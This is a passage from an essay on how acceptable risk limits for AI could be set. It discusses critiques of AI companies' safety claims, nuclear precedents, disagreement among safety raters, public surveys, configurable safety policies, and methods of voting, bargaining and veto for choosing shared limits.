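Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies' limits are not vague by accident. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they accuse the industry of "safety revisionism", keeping engineers' vocabulary while changing its meaning. An engineer's safety case, for instance, concerns a specified use and an agreed limit. A developer that has neither but calls its argument a safety case gains credibility from a method it hasn't followed.

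Khlaaf and West compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb and looked for acceptable risk in accident statistics, proposed limits for nuclear power during an arms race with the Soviet Union. They argue that AI companies cite an arms race with China as a reason to do without such limits. Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the limit for AI in critical systems, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do.

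The policies support part of this criticism. The companies do choose their own lists and limits, and Anthropic cited competition as its reason for giving up an absolute standard. But Anthropic made that change openly, and it recommends that third parties decide which safety arguments are good enough. Khlaaf and West's argument is also more convincing for the military systems they mainly discuss than for a general-purpose chatbot, because an army can specify what a targeting system is for and test it against existing defence standards.

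Defenders of the companies can reply that nobody knows enough to justify a numerical limit. The 1975 American study of reactor safety broke a nuclear accident down into smaller events, such as a pump failure, gave each one a probability and combined them. Jackson and colleagues argue that this method works when engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail. Language models, however, work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Ziosi and colleagues add that there is no historical record from which to estimate the chance of losing control of AI, and that a numerical estimate can give a false sense of precision.

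Suppose an attack with an AI model's help takes five steps, and experts can say only that each step has between a 10% and a 30% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then anywhere from 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵) to about 1 in 400 (0.3⁵). If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a company that assumes 15% for each step gets an estimate of about 1 in 13,000 and passes, while one that assumes 20% gets about 1 in 3,000 and fails. The experts can't say which assumption is right, so a company that wants to pass can choose the lower one.

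The nuclear precedent also has an exception that favours the AI companies. Britain's nuclear regulator leaves deliberate attacks out of its numerical scheme, and much of what AI developers worry about is deliberate misuse.

All this makes it hard to tell whether a model is within a limit, but anyone can still choose a limit. A company could announce that it won't accept more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack per year, then admit that its evidence puts the chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 400. Readers would know that the company hadn't shown its model to be safe by its own standard. If it released the model anyway, it would have to defend that decision on other grounds, such as the model's benefits.

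In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), objects to treating the danger of AI as a fixed probability, like a roll of cosmic dice, because the risk depends on how carefully developers work and whether they are willing to hold a model back. He is right that the probability isn't fixed, but that makes a limit more useful, since a company that can lower the risk needs to know how far to lower it. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that the right choices can't reduce the risks to zero but can make them "very small", which one developer could take to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million.

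## Whose tolerance and whose capacities

A developer that promises to make the risk from its models "very small" is deciding how much risk is acceptable for everyone the models could hurt. It matters who decides because people want different limits and protections. They disagree even about whether an ordinary conversation with a chatbot is safe.

### Raters who disagree about chatbots

Companies that train chatbots pay people to label conversations as safe or unsafe, usually with three to five raters per conversation. Combining their ratings into a single label hides any disagreement. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings of each conversation so that researchers could study the disagreement.

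The part of the dataset described in most detail has 350 conversations of up to five turns, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable answer. The researchers recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by age and by race or ethnicity, and dropped 19 for poor work. The remaining 104 each rated all 350 conversations on 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political controversy and company policy. A rater's overall verdict counted as unsafe if they answered "yes" to any question. Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

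In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from that of the majority of raters in 34% of them (about 119). In about 105 of these, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their labels may reflect what a company wants to avoid as well as what would hurt a reader.

The researchers also measured how much the members of each group agreed with one another. Latino raters agreed significantly more than the other groups on a measure that corrects for chance. White raters scored highest on a simpler measure, the share of a group that picks its most popular answer. The two measures can differ because a group whose members each say "safe" nine times out of ten, at random, will score well on the simpler one even though they agree no more often than chance predicts.

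A majority label can completely hide a group's judgement. If all 21 Asian raters called a conversation unsafe and nobody else did, it would pass by 83 votes to 21.

The study shows more clearly that people disagree than why they do. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes and badly designed questions. People may also disagree about what belongs on the list of harms. For example, a chatbot that promoted a brand could fail on company policy, but a rater who thought this harmless might call the conversation safe even if she was strict about everything else.

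### How much catastrophe people say they would accept

A rater can at least read the conversation she is judging, but people surveyed about catastrophe have to set a limit on something nobody has experienced.

In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians. Of these, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which he says carries a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight. Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. And 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

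These answers are hard to turn into one limit. A 1% risk is 300,000 times as large as 1 in 30 million. If the other half of the sample would accept the 1%, and everybody answered both questions, then at least 44% wanted AI to be as safe as flying and would also accept a far greater risk. They weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, because the aviation question mentioned no benefit and the other offered an enormous one. Fischhoff and his co-authors argued that people accept options, not risks. Similarly, someone who supports the delay prefers a 0.5% risk to a 5% risk but may not find 0.5% tolerable.

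Wording matters in other ways too. The polling company YouGov changed its questions about AI and extinction so that respondents wouldn't have to assume AI could end humanity. It listed AI with eight other possible causes and asked how likely AI was to end the human race. It asked about concern only if the respondent hadn't said it was impossible for AI to do so.

It is also unclear how much a poll answer commits the respondent to. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Voters who thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two may tolerate the danger, think that politicians can't do anything about it, or have answered a strange question without much thought.

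The Australian survey is reasonable evidence that many people would reject the higher limits from Jones's and Bostrom's models, but weak evidence for any particular number. Models built on a benevolent planner, such as Jones's and the one in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), do not use surveys, but somebody has to choose the planner's preferences.

### Models that take the rules as an input

Some developers now let each customer supply its own rules instead of looking for one answer. In *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues have an authorised customer write a *safety config*, a plain-language description of what the model may and may not produce. The config goes into the model's instructions. A games studio can then allow bloody fight scenes that a school forbids, without either retraining the model.

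Models don't reliably follow such a description without training, so the researchers trained them to do so. They generated many configs and several answers to each question, then scored the answers with a heavy penalty for content the config forbade and a lighter one for failing to address the question. The same answer can therefore score well under the studio's config and badly under the school's. The models learned to prefer the answers with lower penalties.

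To test the result, they scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1 and made the score negative if the config didn't permit the answer. A bare refusal scored 0, so a model couldn't get a good average by refusing everything. The trained models did better than models that had only received the config and some examples, including on configs that weren't in the training data.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, applies the same idea to moderation. It takes a written policy and a piece of content, and reasons about them to decide whether the content breaks the policy. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to apply several policies at once. It beat a version of GPT-5, but even the larger of its two sizes got every label right less than half the time. OpenAI also said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could do better on a particular kind of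 content.

Configurable rules suit content because most of the effects fall on people who use the product. If the studio's writers like gore, the school's pupils never see it. (This is only roughly true, since someone can use text that one customer allows to harass a person who never agreed to anything.)

Limits that each place sets for itself don't suit a danger that falls on everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 cities each run an AI system that could start a pandemic, and each city sets its own limit on the yearly chance of that happening. In 999 of them the limit is one in a million, and in the last it is 1 in 1,000. If every system runs at its limit, everyone on Earth faces a chance of about 1 in 500 per year, 2,000 times the limit that nearly every city chose. Half of that chance comes from a single city. People have to agree on a shared limit for this kind of risk or live with the consequences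 of the loosest one.

### Safety as a vague word

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, treat the unsettled definition of safety as a problem of vagueness. In the classic example, someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, and nobody can say which removal makes it stop being a heap. If a power station's yearly risk of killing someone rises from one in a billion by tiny steps, it is just as hard to say at which step the station stops being safe.

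They distinguish three philosophical responses, and match each with the kind of feedback that it encourages designers to collect:

| Response | Where the boundary of "safe" lies | Feedback it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | There is an exact boundary, though we may not know it | People's choices, from which a system can learn their preferences |
| Ontic incomparabilism | Nothing in the world favours one boundary over another, and no scheme covers everyone's values | Refusal by people who reject the system |
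| Semantic indeterminism | A community fixes it through the way its members use the word | Checks that the outcomes are equitable |

Dobbe and colleagues find none of these sufficient. Designers can't learn preferences from behaviour they rarely see, and watching people closely enough to learn them may amount to surveillance. Preferences about extinction risk are harder to learn than preferences about films or groceries, since nobody has a record of choosing between different chances of extinction. Refusal can stop a bad system but doesn't by itself describe a better one. If a community's usage sets the boundary, whoever writes the standard must still decide where it lies, and usage differs between communities.

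The 2019 version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* adds the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that two options can be *on a par*, which means that people can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equal. One sign of parity is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. If a council can't choose between two ways of running the grid, and a £10 discount on one doesn't help, the options may be on a par, because the discount should have decided it if they were exactly equal. Chang thinks that people can then create a reason to choose one option by committing themselves to it. When several groups have a stake, the question is who gets to make that commitment.

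The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face-recognition software, Rekognition, by comparing photographs of members of Congress with a database of arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched some of the members, and 40% of those it misidentified were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the software was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the minimum score for reporting a match, lower than Amazon recommended for such a task. Both sides valued protection from false matches, but they disagreed about whether to judge the software by its recommended settings, which a business customer might agree to, or by what could happen to members of the public who had not agreed to anything.

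Dobbe and colleagues ask designers to look for such choices throughout a system's development. Before building anything, designers should settle who takes part and how a discussion with many participants can still produce workable requirements. When they choose what the model can represent, they should ask whose objections that choice will shut out. They should test the system in the setting where people will use it, as well as in the laboratory. Once the system is running, people need *exit*, the ability to stop using it, and *voice*, a way of raising objections that can lead to changes. If dissent persists, designers should keep open the option of not building the system.

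Leaving does little for someone who faces a planet-wide danger, so people must rely mostly on having a say in decisions about it. At present, they have little say. François and colleagues also found that the communities most affected by harms from AI have too few ways to take part in decisions about safety.

But vagueness is only part of the problem. One council may want a limit of 1 in 100,000 and another 1 in 10,000. Both limits are precise, but the councils still disagree. More discussion may help them understand each other, but *Hard Choices* has no rule for when one of them must give way.

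### A programme on proofs that asks for bargaining

The researchers most committed to mathematical guarantees have met the same difficulty. Safeguarded AI, the British government-funded programme that grew out of Dalrymple's plans, began in 2024 to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through systems that check it against a formal specification. By May 2026 its leaders thought timely international agreement on this had become less likely. They moved £18 million from training models to tools for modelling and proof, and put more emphasis on making society resilient.

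In *Safeguarded AI*, the new version of the programme's thesis, Ammann (2026) writes that specifications reflect choices about "acceptable risk levels or tradeoffs between competing preferences". One of her examples is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Specifying this bound requires a tolerance, a list of harms and a baseline.

Ammann asks for research on how different groups could deliberate about acceptable risk, and on mathematical bargaining methods that could combine their answers even if researchers know only part of what each group wants. The research would succeed if it produced specifications close to what the affected public would endorse after reflection. She adds that a proof's value depends on who is willing to act on it, which is a practical reason to consult the public, whatever one thinks about their rights. If the residents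 near a plant reject the limit in its specification, a flawless proof that the plant meets that limit won't reassure them.

Discussion might also narrow the disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a finding that experts' estimates of the danger differ partly because some have encountered the main arguments about AI safety and others haven't. Discussion can reduce that kind of difference, though it is less likely to reconcile two people who agree on the danger but care about different losses.

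### When every group's limit counts

The city that is choosing how to run its power supply could try to satisfy everybody. Under option A, the AI system runs the grid alone and the staff will probably lose their manual skill. Under option B it only advises them, but a deadly failure is ten times likelier, at 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose the council has three groups of equal size:

| Group | Limit on deadly failure | Limit on lost skill | What it would accept |
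|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks for patients who depend on electricity at home | 1 in 100,000 | none | A |
| Speaks for the grid's operators | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | B |
| Wants both protections | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | Neither |

If the city has to meet everyone's limits, it can use neither system and keeps its old grid, which has no AI. If the old grid has a 2 in 10,000 chance of a deadly failure each year, it also exceeds every group's limit and is more dangerous than either A or B. Then there is no option that everybody would call safe, including changing nothing.

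A vote doesn't necessarily help. If the council votes on each limit separately, the strict limits on deaths and on lost skill each pass by two groups to one. Together they rule out both A and B. The council has then adopted a pair of limits that only one group wanted, although two thirds of its members would have accepted either A or B.

The council could instead vote between A and B. If the third group dislikes losing the skill more than the extra danger, B wins, and the patients face ten times the risk they would under A. A majority vote gives a patient on a ventilator the same weight as a resident who barely notices power cuts. Equal weighting is harder to defend when some of the losers may die than when the losses are modest and the losers may win next time.

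Bargaining takes account of how much each group stands to gain. A standard rule, from the mathematician John Nash, is to choose the option with the largest product of the groups' gains over what happens if they don't agree. Leave out the third group to keep the example short, and add a compromise in which the system runs the grid but the staff take over for one day each month. Suppose the two groups score the options like this:

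| Option | Patients' score | Operators' score | Product of gains over the old grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grid | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 1 | None, because the operators would refuse |
| B | 6 | 8 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| A with a monthly manual day | 9 | 7 | 7 × 2 = 14 |

Nash's rule selects the compromise. It also avoids the need to decide how many lives a skill is worth, because doubling all of one group's scores doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged.

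But the result depends on the fallback. Suppose the operators win a pay rise that applies only if the old grid stays, which raises their score for the old grid from 5 to 6. The products become 8 for B and 7 for the compromise, so the city buys B. The patients are in more danger because the operators would be paid more under the old grid. If the national government would impose A whenever the council failed to agree, the patients would have no reason to bargain. The fallback works like the baseline in a definition of harm, and either somebody chooses it or it happens to benefit somebody.

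Partial knowledge makes this harder. If researchers know only that the operators' gain from the compromise is between 1 and 3, the compromise's product is between 7 and 21, so it could be lower or higher than B's 12. The operators also have a reason to understate that gain if they prefer B. People who haven't been born can't bargain, and neither can people abroad unless someone speaks for them.

A veto would give more protection to those who bear the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026), a three-round survey of 272 experts, asked separately who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is most responsible for dealing with it. Those may be different people. A company that keeps the profits while others bear the danger has an obvious reason to accept too much of it, and a veto removes that temptation.

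It also strongly favors the status quo. If the patients veto B and the operators veto A, the city keeps the old grid, and the patients face twice the danger they rejected in B. If a risk falls on all of humanity and each person has a veto, one objector could stop any system, as one villager could have blocked the waterworks.

A veto for an affected group is easiest to justify when the loss would be permanent, the group gains nothing from the system, and refusing doesn't leave it in greater danger. Few decisions about advanced AI will meet all these conditions, because the people it endangers may also hope it will help cure diseases. Bargaining suits such mixed cases better, provided that the people in most danger aren't also the ones who would be worst off without an agreement. A majority could choose which method to use, but the minority may then object to the method as well as the decision.

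### Keeping the choice open

Since any method can lead to a bad choice, one could protect people's ability to change the choice later. Sen's method of choosing a list through public discussion already requires this. Each side in a dispute could then still hope to prevail later. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely American voters surveyed wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. People also need institutions that can decide when to use the switch. Ammann asks how to preserve the channels through which people keep their institutions roughly aligned with their interests.

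The possibility of error is a strong reason to preserve people's capacity to correct mistakes. Suppose a city has a 20% chance of having chosen the wrong limits for a system that will run for 50 years. If nobody can change the limits, the expected time under the wrong ones is 0.2 × 50 = 10 years. If residents would notice and correct the mistake within five years, the expected time is at most one year. People with different values can accept this calculation because it doesn't depend on which limits are wrong, but it holds only if the city survives the first five years.

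But setting a safety target that always protects the ability to revise means ranking that ability above everything else on the list. If the city chooses B over A, its staff will still be able to take back control, but a deadly failure will be ten times as likely. A resident who cares only about deaths could reasonably say that the council is risking her life to protect somebody else's chance to change his mind later.

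Waiting is the simplest way to keep a choice open, but people can die because of it. If the ten-year delay that most of the Australians supported cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay saves 360 million lives on average, or 36 million for each year of delay. Around 60 million people die each year, so the delay would lose more lives than it saved only if AI could have prevented more than half of all deaths during those ten years. If the catastrophe would kill only one person in ten, the delay saves 3.6 million lives for each year, and AI that prevented 1 death in 16 would outweigh that. The delay might still be right in the second case, for instance if people count later generations, but the argument for it would then depend on more than avoiding error.

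If people can revise a choice, they can also make it worse. Anthropic had promised to reduce risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, but it was free to drop that promise and did. People who want a permanent ban on machines that nobody can switch off want to make one choice irreversible so that later generations can reverse others. A target could make limits easier to tighten than to relax, for example by requiring a simple majority to tighten them and a two-thirds majority to relax them. That would help if the worst mistakes come from accepting too much danger, but it would also make it harder to release a medicine that an overcautious limit had kept from patients.

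The ability to revise is therefore easier to defend as one protected capacity among several, with its own tolerance. The council might accept a 1% chance per year of losing its power to replace the AI system, and a higher chance if the system saved enough lives. It would also have to specify who may replace the system, how quickly, and at what cost, because a right that takes 30 years of litigation to exercise protects hardly anyone. People will disagree about those figures too.
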